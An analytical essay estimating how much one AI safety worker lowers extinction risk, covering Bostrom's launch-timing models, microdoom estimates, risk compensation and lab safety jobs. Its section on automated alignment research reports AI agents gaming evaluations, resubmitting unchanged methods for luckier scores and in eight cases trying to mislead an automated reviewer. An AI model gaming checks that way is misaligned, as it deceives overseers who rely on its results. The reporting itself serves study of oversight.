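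A delay may also reduce risk more at some times than at others. Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once researchers have a finished AGI system to examine, then slow down as they run out of easy problems. He therefore advises building AGI quickly, then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, which would cut a 20% risk to about 14% in less than four months. To gain from a pause of that length, an 80-year-old would need a cut of only about 1.2 percentage points, and even the man of 90 would need 4.3. A short pause at that stage could therefore be in almost everyone's interest, while a year's delay early on could be bad for the old.

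### Doubts about the extra years

The 1,400-year figure has become well known. IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026) reported a range of 1,200 to 1,400 years and called it theoretical. One LessWrong reader complained that the number looked arbitrary and that a million or a billion years would have made immediate launch best in nearly every case. Bostrom agreed that he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, but said the models with discounting and diminishing value would still often favour waiting.

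The reader's claim is false even for the model without refinements. With a risk of 50% and progress of 10%, raising the assumed lifespan from 1,400 years to a million shortens the best wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1. A much shorter lifespan does change the result. If success would give people 60 more years where they now have 40, the best wait at a risk of 20% rises from eight months to almost eleven years. Someone deciding whether delay is good for them therefore needs to know whether superintelligence would largely defeat ageing in time to help them, but the exact lifespan after that hardly matters.

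People weighing a delay also need to know whether they would get the life-extending treatment. One reader of Bostrom's paper suggested that only about 3,000 billionaires might live to 1,400, which would raise the average life expectancy of eight billion people by less than five hours. The paper leaves out most questions about who would benefit, and its figures for the average person are reliable for an individual only if the cures spread widely.

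Other readers asked about ways to survive the wait. Cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope that later technology can revive them, would reduce the conflict. If freezing had a 50% chance of working, the 80-year-old's effective chance of being lost during the year would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and the reduction in AI risk needed to justify waiting would fall from 4.2 points to about 2.1. Bostrom thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, but very few people use them. He also agrees that better medicine for ageing would justify a longer wait, though he says progress has been slow. One critic objected that he models such a breakthrough without estimating how likely it is. This omission matters, particularly for younger people, who have the most time to benefit.

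The life-expectancy models also count death, or zero more years of life, as the worst outcome, but some outcomes may be worse. A LessWrong commenter, for example, feared that a few powerful people could use obedient AI to keep everyone else in inescapable servitude. If some outcomes are worse than death, the highest acceptable risk is lower, and safety work that prevents them is worth more to the person doing it.

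### Selfish and altruistic timing

*Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* considers a 55-year-old in a world where AGI could arrive today with a 50% risk of extinction or in 70 years with a 1% risk. They would almost certainly die before the later date, when they would be 125, so the 99% chance of a good outcome is worth nothing to them personally. If they would otherwise live another 25 years, taking the gamble today raises their life expectancy as long as success would give them more than 50 years.

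A child of 5 would be 75 at the later date. Waiting gives the child better odds of seeing the good outcome if their chance of living to 75 is above about 51%, as it is in rich countries. The case for waiting is even stronger for future generations, because it cuts the chance that they never exist from 50% to 1%.

A commenter replied that the main divide is between people who care about the long-term future and people who don't, which is largely right. Someone with a person-affecting view could be entirely unselfish and still accept the coin flip, because it raises average life expectancy from 40 years to 700. But people who care only about the present generation still have to choose between the interests of the 55-year-old and those of the child.

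A LessWrong reader reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations, and found that they would delay AI much longer than purely selfish people would. If the risk of extinction starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, selfish people would wait eight months and have a life expectancy of 1,120 years. The others would accept 1,008 years and wait about 11 years. The risk would then be about 6%, compared with about 19% after eight months. But nearly a quarter of the people alive at the start would die during the wait, and in reality most of them would be old.

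Jan Kulveit, another LessWrong commenter, objected that a count of good years leaves out things ordinary people want, such as for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and, in some cases, to live in a world they can understand. Bostrom answered that people also love their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, and that AI might help people understand the world better. He accepted that a wish for the world to survive belongs in the analysis, but he had left extinction's effect on future generations for later work. This is a large omission for contributors, most of whom want the world to survive.

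Haggstrom doubts that people would accept anything like these gambles, even for themselves. He suggests that the average person wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but the claim is plausible for people in good health. He also thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

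When Kulveit made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the trade-offs. The surgery comparison is weakest here because a patient chooses an operation only for themselves, while superintelligence arrives on the same date for everyone. A launch date that suits a man of 90 exposes a boy of 5 to the same risk.

Another criticism concerns a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. In his simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to certain death for 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. A LessWrong reader thought most people would find the second option morally repugnant, and that anyone who cares about the future should find the first even worse because it probably leaves no survivors to rebuild.

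Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match, and that some people object to very unequal results even when everybody had the same chance. The criticism is a good reason not to use this model to decide for humanity, but it doesn't change the calculation for a selfish person who doesn't know which group they will be in, because both deals give that person a 3% chance of a very long life.

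### Safety work that doesn't cost time

The conflict disappears when work makes AI safer without changing when it arrives. Nobody has to survive an extra year, so the chance of a good outcome rises from 1 − P to 1 − P + d for everyone alive at that time. Even a small reduction in risk helps, whether the person is 20 or 90.

Research into making AI systems do what people intend usually lowers the risk without delaying AI, as long as it fits into the time available. It can also reduce the need for delay. In Bostrom's table, at a risk of 50%, raising safety progress from 10% to 50% a year cuts the best wait from 9.4 years to 3.9. McAleese recommends differential technological development, or speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, which can also lower the risk without delaying AI.

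Much practical work affects both safety and timing. A test that developers must run before releasing a system may uncover a fatal flaw, but it may also delay the release. Bostrom modelled tests whose results decide when to launch. In one scenario the tests shortened the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2, and in another they lengthened it from 1.5 years to 3.0. To judge whether such work is good for them, a person has to compare the safety gained with the time lost.

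A single contributor changes the date and the risk only slightly, so the one-year test can be scaled down to a day. With P at 20%, each day of delay has to avert about 110 microdooms to improve an 80-year-old's chances, but only about 2 to improve a young adult's. The same thresholds apply in reverse to safety work that accidentally speeds AI up. Work that brings AI forward by a day and adds 50 microdooms would improve the 80-year-old's chances but worsen the young adult's.

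## How much one contributor changes the global risk

Nobody has measured how much one extra person working on AI safety lowers the chance of a catastrophe, because that would require comparing many worlds with safety fields of different sizes. Instead, people guess how much the whole field could lower the risk and then work out one person's share. The best-known attempt is the 2023 forum post that defined the microdoom. Its three models start from a field of about 350 people and an existential risk from AI above 20%.

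### Three models from 2023

The logarithmic model assumes diminishing returns. Every doubling of the workforce lowers the risk by the same number of percentage points, so each new person adds less than the one before. The model supposes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 people would lower the risk by 20 points, for example from 30% to 10%. With N people at work, the reduction is

reduction = 0.2 × ln(N) / ln(100,000)

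and adding one person to the 350 lowers the risk by a further

0.2 × (1/350) / ln(100,000) ≈ 0.0000496

That is just under 50 microdooms, which the post gives as 49. The ideal size hardly affects the result. If it were ten million people instead of 100,000, the newcomer would still avert about 35 microdooms. The other two inputs matter much more. Halving the 20 points or doubling the current workforce would halve the result.

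The linear model assumes that every recruit contributes equally, without diminishing returns. It also assumes that growing the field from 350 people to 10,000 would lower the risk by ten percentage points, so each recruit averts 0.1/9,650, or about 10 microdooms.

The Pareto model allows for large differences between people. It assumes that the 350 people already lower the risk by ten percentage points and that 10% of them account for 90% of that reduction.

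| Position among the 350 | Microdooms averted |
|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 14 |
| 30th percentile | 20 |
| Median | 31 |
| 70th percentile | 61 |
| 90th percentile | 269 |
| Mean | 286 |

The mean is higher than the 90th percentile because a few people at the top pull it up. On these assumptions, the best 35 would avert around 2,500 microdooms each.

All three models assume a total reduction of 20 or 10 points, which nobody measured, and divide it among contributors. The post concluded that one more professional averts at least one microdoom under every model, but that result follows from the assumed totals. Someone who thinks that even 100,000 people would lower the risk by less than 0.4 points gets less than one microdoom from the logarithmic model.

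The totals also require a high global risk, because nobody can remove 20 points from a risk of 3%.

### A larger field

The size of the workforce is the only input that people can count, even roughly. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours put it at about 400 in January 2023, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000, according to *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people*. The logarithmic result falls from 87 microdooms at 200 people to 17 at 1,000.

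A September 2025 count found about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. Readers pointed out that it left out many Chinese groups and undercounted at least one American centre. One reader noticed that the same person's earlier counts had all been too low, and suspected that this one was too low by 50% to 100%. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important challenges from AI.

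| People in the field | Microdooms averted by one more |
|---|---|
| 350 (the 2023 model) | 50 |
| 1,100 (the 2025 count) | 16 |
| 1,450 (the 2025 count, if growth continued at the same rate) | 12 |
| 3,000 (one reading of "a few thousand") | 6 |

The value of one more person has therefore fallen by a factor of three to eight since 2023, if the other assumptions still hold. If the risk of extinction from AI is only 0.4%, as superforecasters once estimated, and a field of 1,100 people could eventually eliminate it, a newcomer would reduce the risk by about 0.3 microdooms.

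The estimate also depends on who counts as a safety worker. Many of these people work on making current products behave as intended, which may have little to do with extinction. If only 200 do relevant work, adding one more person to that group would avert 87 microdooms, but adding someone to product work might avert none.

### Two attempts from 2026

A first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania tried to estimate the minimum value of a safety career, using inputs meant to be pessimistic. The student assumed a 0.75% chance of AI catastrophe and a 5% relative cut in that risk for every doubling of total research effort. A new graduate would have 3.6 working years before AGI, worth about 1.7 years of an average researcher's output, out of roughly 15,000 such years for the whole field. The student also assumed that someone else would have done 70% of the graduate's work anyway.

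Multiplying those inputs gives about 0.02 microdooms. The student still valued the career as equivalent to $13.6 million in donations to effective global health charities, mostly because the estimate counted about 90 billion present and future people as at stake.

The 0.75% figure was a mistake. The student had attributed it to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, and one of its members replied that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. Using 25%, the career averts about 0.6 microdooms. The student left the post up with a warning that other numbers might also be wrong.

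With the corrected risk, the student's model and the 2023 logarithmic model agree closely about the field as a whole. Doubling the field lowers the risk by 1.25 points in one and 1.2 points in the other. Their estimates of an individual's effect still differ by a factor of about 26, because the student's graduate has a short career, produces less than an average researcher and partly replaces someone else. The agreement is weak evidence that doubling the field would lower the risk this much, since the 5% came from a suggestion in a forum comment.

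In a LessWrong writer's low estimate, a field of 10,000 researchers has a 1% chance of lowering the risk by one percentage point, so each researcher averts 0.01 microdooms (one-in-a-million chances of doom). In the middle estimate, a field of 2,500 has an even chance of lowering the risk by five points, and each researcher averts 10 microdooms. Saving one present-day life would then take a researcher about a year of work on the low estimate and five minutes on the middle one. The writer also tried a high estimate, in which everyone lives until the heat death of the universe, but the calculator failed.

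| Estimate | Microdooms per person |
|---|---|
| 2023, Pareto model, mean | 286 |
| 2023, logarithmic model | 49 |
| 2023, Pareto model, median | 31 |
| 2023, logarithmic model with 1,100 workers | 16 |
| 2023, linear model | 10 |
| 2026, LessWrong middle estimate | 10 |
| 2026, student's model with 25% risk | 0.6 |
| 2026, student's model as published | 0.02 |
| 2026, LessWrong low estimate | 0.01 |

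The highest figure is almost 30,000 times the lowest, and every author in the table thinks safety work is valuable.

### What the next person adds

The estimates differ partly because some are averages and others are marginal effects. On the logarithmic curve, 350 people lower the risk by about 10.2 percentage points, an average of 291 microdooms each, while the 351st adds only 50. The Pareto mean of 286 is also an average, ten percentage points divided by 350 people. A newcomer who took it as a forecast of their own effect would be about six times too optimistic, even if all the assumptions were right. The LessWrong figures have the same problem because they divide a whole field's achievement by its headcount.

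A field's first members usually take the most promising problems, so an additional member tends to contribute less than the average. The opposite can happen when one kind of worker is scarce. A review of hiring from spring 2026 found plenty of junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. A good research manager who enables five juniors to do useful work could contribute more than the average member.

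A recruit's effect also depends on how replaceable they are. Suppose a job averts 16 microdooms and the runner-up would have done it 90% as well. Taking the job then averts 1.6, adjusted for the effect of whatever the runner-up does instead. The same review reports that many training fellowships for safety research accept under 3% of applicants, and it projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete one in 2026. A typical applicant for a junior research job therefore probably has a close substitute.

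But some organisations reject hundreds of applicants and still leave the job open, especially in operations and senior management. Someone who can fill such a job does not displace another suitable applicant. The student's 30%, which the student called a judgement call, is somewhere between these cases.

Donors face a similar problem, because money lowers the risk only if it pays for something that would not otherwise happen. In 2026, only 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide were distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AI safety, and they were leaving promising projects unfunded because they lacked time to assess them. A donation to a large fund may therefore sit unspent for a while. A donor could do more by finding and funding a good project directly, but that takes much of a grantmaker's knowledge.

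### Nobody knows where they will land

In the Pareto model, a random entrant to the field has an expected effect of 286 microdooms but a less than one in ten chance of reaching that figure. The most likely result is a few dozen. People can't easily tell in advance whether they will reach 286, because the value of research often depends on whether a later system has the flaw that the research addresses.

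The model may exaggerate the inequality. In a study of Norwegian universities that the student used, the most productive fifth of tenured staff produced half the output, which is much less extreme than a tenth producing nine tenths. But this comparison is inconclusive because it counts publications, and two researchers can each write ten papers while only one changes how companies train their AI models.

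In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known argument against taking expected values literally when they come from multiplying a tiny, uncertain probability by an enormous stake. According to *My notes on why we can't take expected value estimates*, he argued that decisions should give more weight to well-grounded estimates than to shaky ones, and that a method that relies only on rough expected values is flawed.

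In Bayesian reasoning, a new estimate should move a prior belief only as far as its reliability justifies. Suppose someone's prior guess is that a career of this kind averts 0.1 microdooms, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten. A model then estimates 10 microdooms, with an uncertainty of a factor of a hundred. If both errors are bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the model's estimate gets a fifth of the weight, and the best guess rises only to about 0.25. If the model's uncertainty were a factor of three, the best guess would rise to about 4.

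This doesn't show that safety work is worthless. Karnofsky was arguing against the view that even a slight chance of an astronomical benefit justifies almost anything, and he didn't claim that the Bayesian adjustment rules out all work on existential risk. The adjustment also depends on the prior, and people disagree about which prior is sensible for something that has never happened. Still, the 2023 estimates have errors much larger than a factor of three, so a careful reader would move their own estimate only part of the way towards them.

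### A large danger and a small influence

A Pascal's mugging is a demand for a real sacrifice in return for a minuscule chance of a gigantic benefit. Some people dismiss AI safety work as a Pascal's mugging, and its defenders often reply that the chance of an AI catastrophe is high. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, argues that this reply doesn't address the objection.

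The case for acting against a risk depends on the probability that your own action makes the difference. In an example from Thornley's post, God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everybody to heaven or everybody to hell. A stranger in an alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for your wallet. The 50% chance of hell is no reason to hand over the wallet, because the chance that the stranger can affect the toss is negligible.

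Thornley nevertheless thinks this probability is high enough for AI safety, because almost anyone is at most about four acquaintances away from a president or the head of an AI company. This is a weak reason, since hundreds of millions of people are equally close to a president and a message loses force each time it is passed on. Another reader made the point more strongly by arguing that politicians and their staff are fairly easy to meet, many already distrust large technology companies, and neither American party has taken a fixed position on AI.

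Another reply is that it makes sense for a group to take many small actions that add up to a large change, even if each seems negligible alone. In the logarithmic model, adding 10,000 people to the present 1,100 would lower the risk by about four percentage points, although each would contribute only four microdooms on average. This is a good argument for a government or a movement deciding what to fund. It is weaker for one person choosing alone, whose decision doesn't affect whether the other 9,999 join.

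*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* observes that people routinely insure and guard against one-in-a-million risks. By that standard, most of the estimates above are not suspiciously small. Sixteen microdooms is a 1 in 63,000 chance of making the difference. Only the lowest estimates, around 1 in 50 million or 1 in 100 million, begin to resemble Pascal's mugging.

### When developers respond to safety by taking more risk

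All these estimates assume that safety work makes the world safer. Several readers of the student's post thought ensuring this was the hard part. One wrote that even useless work does harm, because it attracts attention and encourages false hope. Another thought that much past research had backfired by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development.

The possibility that a larger field would raise the risk reduces the expected benefit. If there is a 90% chance that doubling the field cuts the risk by a tenth and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by a tenth, the expected cut is 8%, and it falls to zero if the two outcomes are equally likely.

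Economists have studied one way in which safety measures can fail, called risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. A model on the Effective Altruism Forum applies the idea to AI. Outsiders do an amount S of safety work, and a single developer then chooses how capable a system to deploy. If C is its capability, then

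chance of survival = e^(−C/S)

developer's expected payoff = (C + k) × e^(−C/S)

A catastrophe is worth zero to the developer, and k is how much better than catastrophe the developer considers life without the new system. The payoff is highest at C = S − k, provided that S is larger than k. Putting this back into the first formula gives

chance of survival = e^(−(1 − k/S))

If the developer considers life without the new AI as bad as a catastrophe, k is zero and the chance of survival is 37% however much safety work anyone does. Doubling S lets the developer deploy twice the capability at the same risk, and the developer does so. If k is positive, which seems more likely, additional safety work makes survival less likely, because a cautious developer who would otherwise have deployed nothing now finds it worthwhile to deploy something dangerous.

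That result holds only if capability can grow without limit, but a developer may run out of chips, money or ideas. The table shows the chance of survival when k is 1.

| Safety work | Capability stays at 1 | Developer chooses freely | Developer can't go above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 78% | 47% | 47% |
| 10 | 90% | 41% | 74% |
| 20 | 95% | 39% | 86% |

If there is a limit, safety work does harm until the developer reaches it and does good afterwards. Aviation may have followed this path. If aeroplanes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' first machines, almost nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. Once flying was common, further improvements made each flight much safer, and airlines had little to gain from recklessness.

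If the developer believes there is twice as much safety work as there really is, the chance of survival in the free-choice case with S at 4 falls from 47% to 17%. Work that exposes weaknesses in existing safeguards may therefore be safer than work that only makes a system look reliable.

The evidence for risk compensation is mixed. It seems strong in NASCAR racing, where slightly more speed can win a race, but many studies of ordinary drivers found little or no compensation. Most safety measures appear to do some good in studies. Compensation may also take years to appear, because drivers have to notice that their cars are safer before they change how they drive.

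Whether the model fits AI depends mainly on how much developers hold back out of fear. One commenter saw little sign of such restraint and expected developers to go at nearly full speed whatever the danger. If so, safety work has almost no restraint to weaken, and it reduces risk as it normally would. The model's author largely accepted this but expected restraint to become more common once AI offered immense benefits at serious risk. The commenter argued that even then, much technical research would help developers agree on how dangerous a system is, making the most optimistic of them less likely to press ahead alone.

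AI developers pay for safety research that protects their brands and keeps them out of court, so an outsider who does this research for free may only save them money, which they can spend on making AI more capable. A 2026 forum post argued that this effect had grown since an AI hacked Hugging Face, because the incident gave developers a stronger commercial reason to invest in safety. The post also suggested that preventing small accidents can do harm by removing warnings that would push governments to act.

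The point about spending is persuasive for fixes that every customer wants, but much less so for research on dangers that would appear only in far more capable systems, which no customer is asking about. The argument about warnings is riskier to act on, because someone who lets small accidents happen has to be confident that they will stay small.

### Safety research inside AI companies

The dispute is sharpest over jobs at the companies building the most advanced systems. Remmelt Ellen, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argued that such jobs do more harm than good, even when they are on a safety team. Methods for inspecting and steering a model also help turn it into a product. Research on dangerous abilities can give other people ideas for building them. Managers under competitive pressure can move safety staff to commercial projects, and those who refuse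 may lose their jobs. A respected safety team also helps a company recruit idealists, impress politicians and reassure customers.

Ellen also thinks that safety research can't catch up with the complexity of the models, which other engineers keep increasing. If that is right, the research has small benefits and its effects are mostly harmful. This claim applies to the whole technical approach, so someone who expects the approach to work will weigh the other drawbacks very differently.

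80,000 Hours, which listed jobs at these companies, replied that such jobs can be the best career step for some people, even outside the safety teams. A commenter on Ellen's post defended this view, arguing that if a safety-minded person turns down the job, the company will hire someone a little less skilled and less worried and get almost the same publicity benefit. A worried employee may also persuade colleagues, and an engineer outside the safety team may be harder to dismiss and better placed to see what the company is building.

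A replaceable employee does little harm by helping to build a product, since someone else would have built it. For the same reason, a replaceable safety researcher does little good. Either can still make a difference through personal conviction, but an employer can limit that difference by ignoring or dismissing the person.

Ellen answered that it is a mistake to consider one job at a time. If 80,000 Hours and similar groups stopped recommending the companies, a whole community might withdraw its approval and start trying to restrict them. Defenders of safety work use the same reasoning about groups to answer the charge of Pascal's mugging, while Ellen applies it to staying away from the companies. The argument depends on enough people acting together, so the commenter's reasoning is closer to the truth for someone deciding alone.

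None of this settles whether safety work in general raises or lowers the global risk. The harms Ellen describes apply mostly to research that also improves a product, and hardly at all to advising a legislature. A contributor can reduce the chance of doing harm by choosing work that no company would sell.

### When AI agents do the research

The models count people, but AI agents can now do some of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and leaking private information, in small open AI models. For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on a single chip, and used the scores to plan the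 next attempt.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten problems. The improvements also appeared on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field each had up to eight hours to propose methods, covering seven of the ten problems. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results. The researchers cost $150 an hour and each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost less than one researcher's working day.

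The contest was uneven because the researchers couldn't test and revise the ideas they submitted, while the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison, and say the strongest researchers at leading companies might have done better.

In another experiment, the agents worked on a much more advanced model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model than itself, and raised that version's score on a behavioural test to 65%. The released version scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

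On the simplest reading, cheap AI agents reduce the value of adding another person to the field. If agents did the work of 9,000 people, the field would have the equivalent of about 10,000, and under the logarithmic model a newcomer would avert fewer than 2 microdooms instead of 16. This applies most clearly to people who would spend their careers improving a model's score on an existing test. Companies also have commercial reasons to fix many of the problems these people would work on, so either agents or the companies' own work could replace their contribution.

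Other people could become more valuable. The agents need a test to measure improvement, and some dangers have none, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to study. A person who identifies such a danger and builds a good test for it could enable the agents to start hundreds of attempts. Other failures may appear only after an AI has worked for days, which makes each attempt slow and expensive.

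The agents also need monitoring. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score. In eight of these, agents tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the cheats became a reported method, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and the tests made cheating fairly easy to define. An agent's mistakes could go unnoticed in research where only human judgement can tell a good result from a bad one.

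Someone choosing a career now also has to consider when they would start work. The student's graduate starts in 2029, and by then agents may be able to build the tests too.

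## What the work is worth to the contributor's own safety

Suppose a career in AI safety averts 30 microdooms, close to the median in the 2023 Pareto model. If the worker has a 90% chance of being alive when the catastrophe comes and dying in it, their risk of death falls by 30 × 0.9, or 27 micromorts. A young adult with a 0.1% chance of dying each year faces that much risk from ordinary causes every ten days. At 286 microdooms, the mean in the same model, the worker's risk falls by about 257 micromorts, or roughly three months of a young adult's ordinary risk.

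The 90% figure applies to someone fairly young facing a catastrophe that kills everybody. For a 90-year-old man, averting 30 microdooms removes only 1.6 micromorts if the danger is ten years away. At any age, the gain is about half as large if an AI takeover kills half of all people, which is Greenblatt's average guess.

### The price of a small risk

Many governments use a measure called the value of a statistical life to decide whether a small improvement in safety is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental guidance* (2021) describes it as the cost people are willing to bear to reduce risks that could kill them. The department currently uses $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen.

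The name is misleading, because nobody is pricing a particular person's life. If 100,000 people each faced a one-in-100,000 chance of death and would each pay $142 to remove it, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one death on average. Each person would be paying $14.20 per micromort. The figure doesn't measure how much money anyone would accept in return for certain death.

At a round $10 million per life, each micromort is worth $10, so the 27 micromorts are worth $270 and the 257 are worth about $2,600. The official American figure raises these to about $380 and $3,700. Over a full career of about 80,000 hours, $270 comes to a third of a cent per hour.

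### If success brings a very long life

The official figure reflects what people with ordinary lifespans will pay. Someone who dies in an AI catastrophe might lose much more. If a successful transition would give them Bostrom's 1,400 years instead of the 40 they could otherwise expect, they have 35 times as many years at stake. If every year counts equally, each micromort is worth $350, and the $270 becomes about $9,500.

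The table applies both values to several of the earlier estimates, using $10 million per statistical life and a 90% chance of dying in the catastrophe.

| Estimate of one person's effect | Microdooms | Worth to that person, 40 years at stake | Worth to that person, 1,400 years at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Pareto model, average of the top tenth | 2,500 | $22,500 | $790,000 |
| 2023, Pareto model, mean | 286 | $2,600 | $90,000 |
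| The example above | 30 | $270 | $9,500 |
| 2023, logarithmic model with 1,100 workers | 16 | $144 | $5,000 |
| 2026, student's model with 25% risk | 0.6 | $5.40 | $190 |
| 2026, LessWrong low estimate | 0.01 | 9 cents | $3 |

Most of the spread comes from the number of microdooms, which varies by a factor of 250,000. The assumed lifespan changes the answer by a factor of 35, and the worker's age can change it by a factor of 17 or more. Replacing the round $10 million with the official figure adds only 42%. A better estimate of the microdooms would therefore improve the answer most, although they are also the hardest part to estimate.

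The factor of 35 depends on treating a year of life in the distant future as equal to one now. American regulators have argued about a much milder version of this idea. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission decided to value the life of anyone under 18 at twice the adult figure, or up to about $26 million. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the commission withdrew the rule in February 2026 and returned to a single value for all ages. The Federal Register notice (2026) cites W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University, who had told the commission there was "no sound rationale" for its approach.

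The reversal is weak evidence against counting years equally, because the commission was also worried about lawsuits and no regulator has had to set a monetary value on centuries of extra life. Still, it means official practice does not support multiplying the value of a life by the number of years left in it.

Bostrom's refinements also shrink the multiplier. If future years are discounted at 3% a year, 40 years of life are worth about 23 years today and 1,400 are worth about 33. If each extra year is worth less than the one before, the factor of 35 falls to about 14.

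| How the worker values 1,400 years | 30 microdooms | 286 microdooms |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 40 years | $270 | $2,600 |
| With 3% discounting | $390 | $3,700 |
| With diminishing value of extra years | $3,800 | $36,000 |
| Every year counts equally | $9,500 | $90,000 |

Life extension therefore gives someone who discounts the future at an ordinary rate little extra reason to work on safety. The long life is also uncertain. In the 2023 simulation, 43 of every 55 people who survive AGI live to see ageing solved, which lowers the $9,500 to about $7,400. *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, the simulation's write-up, assumes that at least 60% of people with the option of a very long life would take it. The $270 figure applies to anyone who is sure they would decline.

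A reader who finds the $90,000 convincing can test that reaction on a more familiar risk. The simulation's author gave a day's skiing as an example of a one-micromort risk, and suggested that a selfish person should ask whether the day is worth a millionth of their life after AGI. A millionth of 1,400 years is about twelve hours, which the skier may never get to enjoy, so a keen skier could sensibly say yes, though the author expected a reasonable person usually to say no. If so, the same person shouldn't give up much to avoid 27 micromorts, or even 257.

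### A calculation from 2009

People interested in AI risk were already doing this sort of arithmetic in *Optimal Strategies for Reducing Existential Risk*, the LessWrong thread that opened on 31 August 2009. One participant supposed that 1,000 activists could together raise the chance of a good outcome from advanced AI from 0.1 to 0.2. An average activist's share would then be

0.1 / 1,000 = 1 in 10,000

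In the comment, the participant divided by 10,000 instead of 1,000 and got 1 in 100,000. They then argued that a selfish person would join only if the good outcome mattered 100,000 times as much to them as the ordinary things they would give up, such as a nice house or an expensive family. The participant doubted that anyone valued the future so highly, and concluded that the movement had to rely on people who put others first, unless someone arranged rewards or punishments. With the division corrected, the good outcome has to matter only 10,000 times as much.

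The selfish case still fails after the correction. If a nicer house would make 40 years of life 5% better, it is worth about two good years. The participant thought a disaster was at least 15 years away. If success means living 1,400 years and failure means living 15, the difference is 1,385 years, or about 690 times the value of the house. That is well short of the 10,000 needed. The selfish case would hold if success meant living more than about 20,000 years and every year counted equally. With the uncorrected figure, it would have taken about 200,000 years.

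The corrected share still has some value to a selfish person. One ten-thousandth of 1,385 years is about 51 days, so an average activist would benefit overall if they gave up the equivalent of less than seven weeks of good life to do the work. That might justify giving up some evenings and weekends, but not the house.

One in 10,000 is 100 microdooms, over three times the figure in the opening example. But that is an average, and on a logarithmic curve like the one in the 2023 model, one more activist would avert only about 14 microdooms.

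Another argument in the thread would make a contributor's prospects look much better. Suppose you are the only person likely to give $1 billion to reducing existential risk, and that the world has a 1% chance of surviving the century without the money and a 60% chance with it. You start a company that has a one-in-a-thousand chance (an invented figure) of earning the billion. Because you are dead in most futures where the company fails, it has succeeded in nearly 6% of the futures where you are alive. The comment proposed that promising the profits to the cause could greatly raise your estimate of the company's chance of success.

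One reply said that basing decisions on this reasoning is a confusion, which seems right. Your overall chance of survival has risen only from 1% to 1.06%, and the company is as likely to fail as before. The proposal's defender answered with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. You could then try to make death less likely, or try only to improve life in the branches where you survive. Someone who did only the second would gain nothing from a lower risk of extinction. The defender gave some weight to both aims, but more to quality of life. Most people who look before crossing the road value their survival more than that.

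### Looking after yourself instead

A person who wants to survive the transition can do things other than lower the global risk. An appendix to *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* compares several of these options by which outcomes they make more and less likely.

| Choice | Makes less likely | Makes more likely | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work | Dying from AGI | Surviving AGI | At least a few microdooms |
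| Healthy living, avoiding danger | Dying before AGI | Living until AGI | About one percentage point |
| Brain preservation | Dying before AGI, in a sense | Living until AGI, in a sense | No estimate |
| Delaying AGI | Dying from AGI | Surviving AGI, but also dying before it | No estimate |
| Accelerating AGI | Dying before AGI | Living until AGI, but also dying from it | No estimate |

One percentage point is 10,000 micromorts, hundreds of times the 27 in the opening example. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because someone who avoids a heart attack still has to survive AGI. Of every 90 people who reach AGI in the simulation, 55 survive it and 43 live to see ageing solved. Healthy living therefore raises the chance of seeing ageing solved by about 4,800 in a million. A career that averts 30 microdooms raises it by about 21 in a million, and one that averts 286 raises it by about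 200.

The one-percentage-point figure is the author's intuition. It would cut this person's 10% chance of dying before AGI by a tenth, which is plausible for a smoker who quits but optimistic for someone who already exercises and drives carefully. Even if the true figure were ten times smaller, healthy living would still do more for the person than 286 microdooms.

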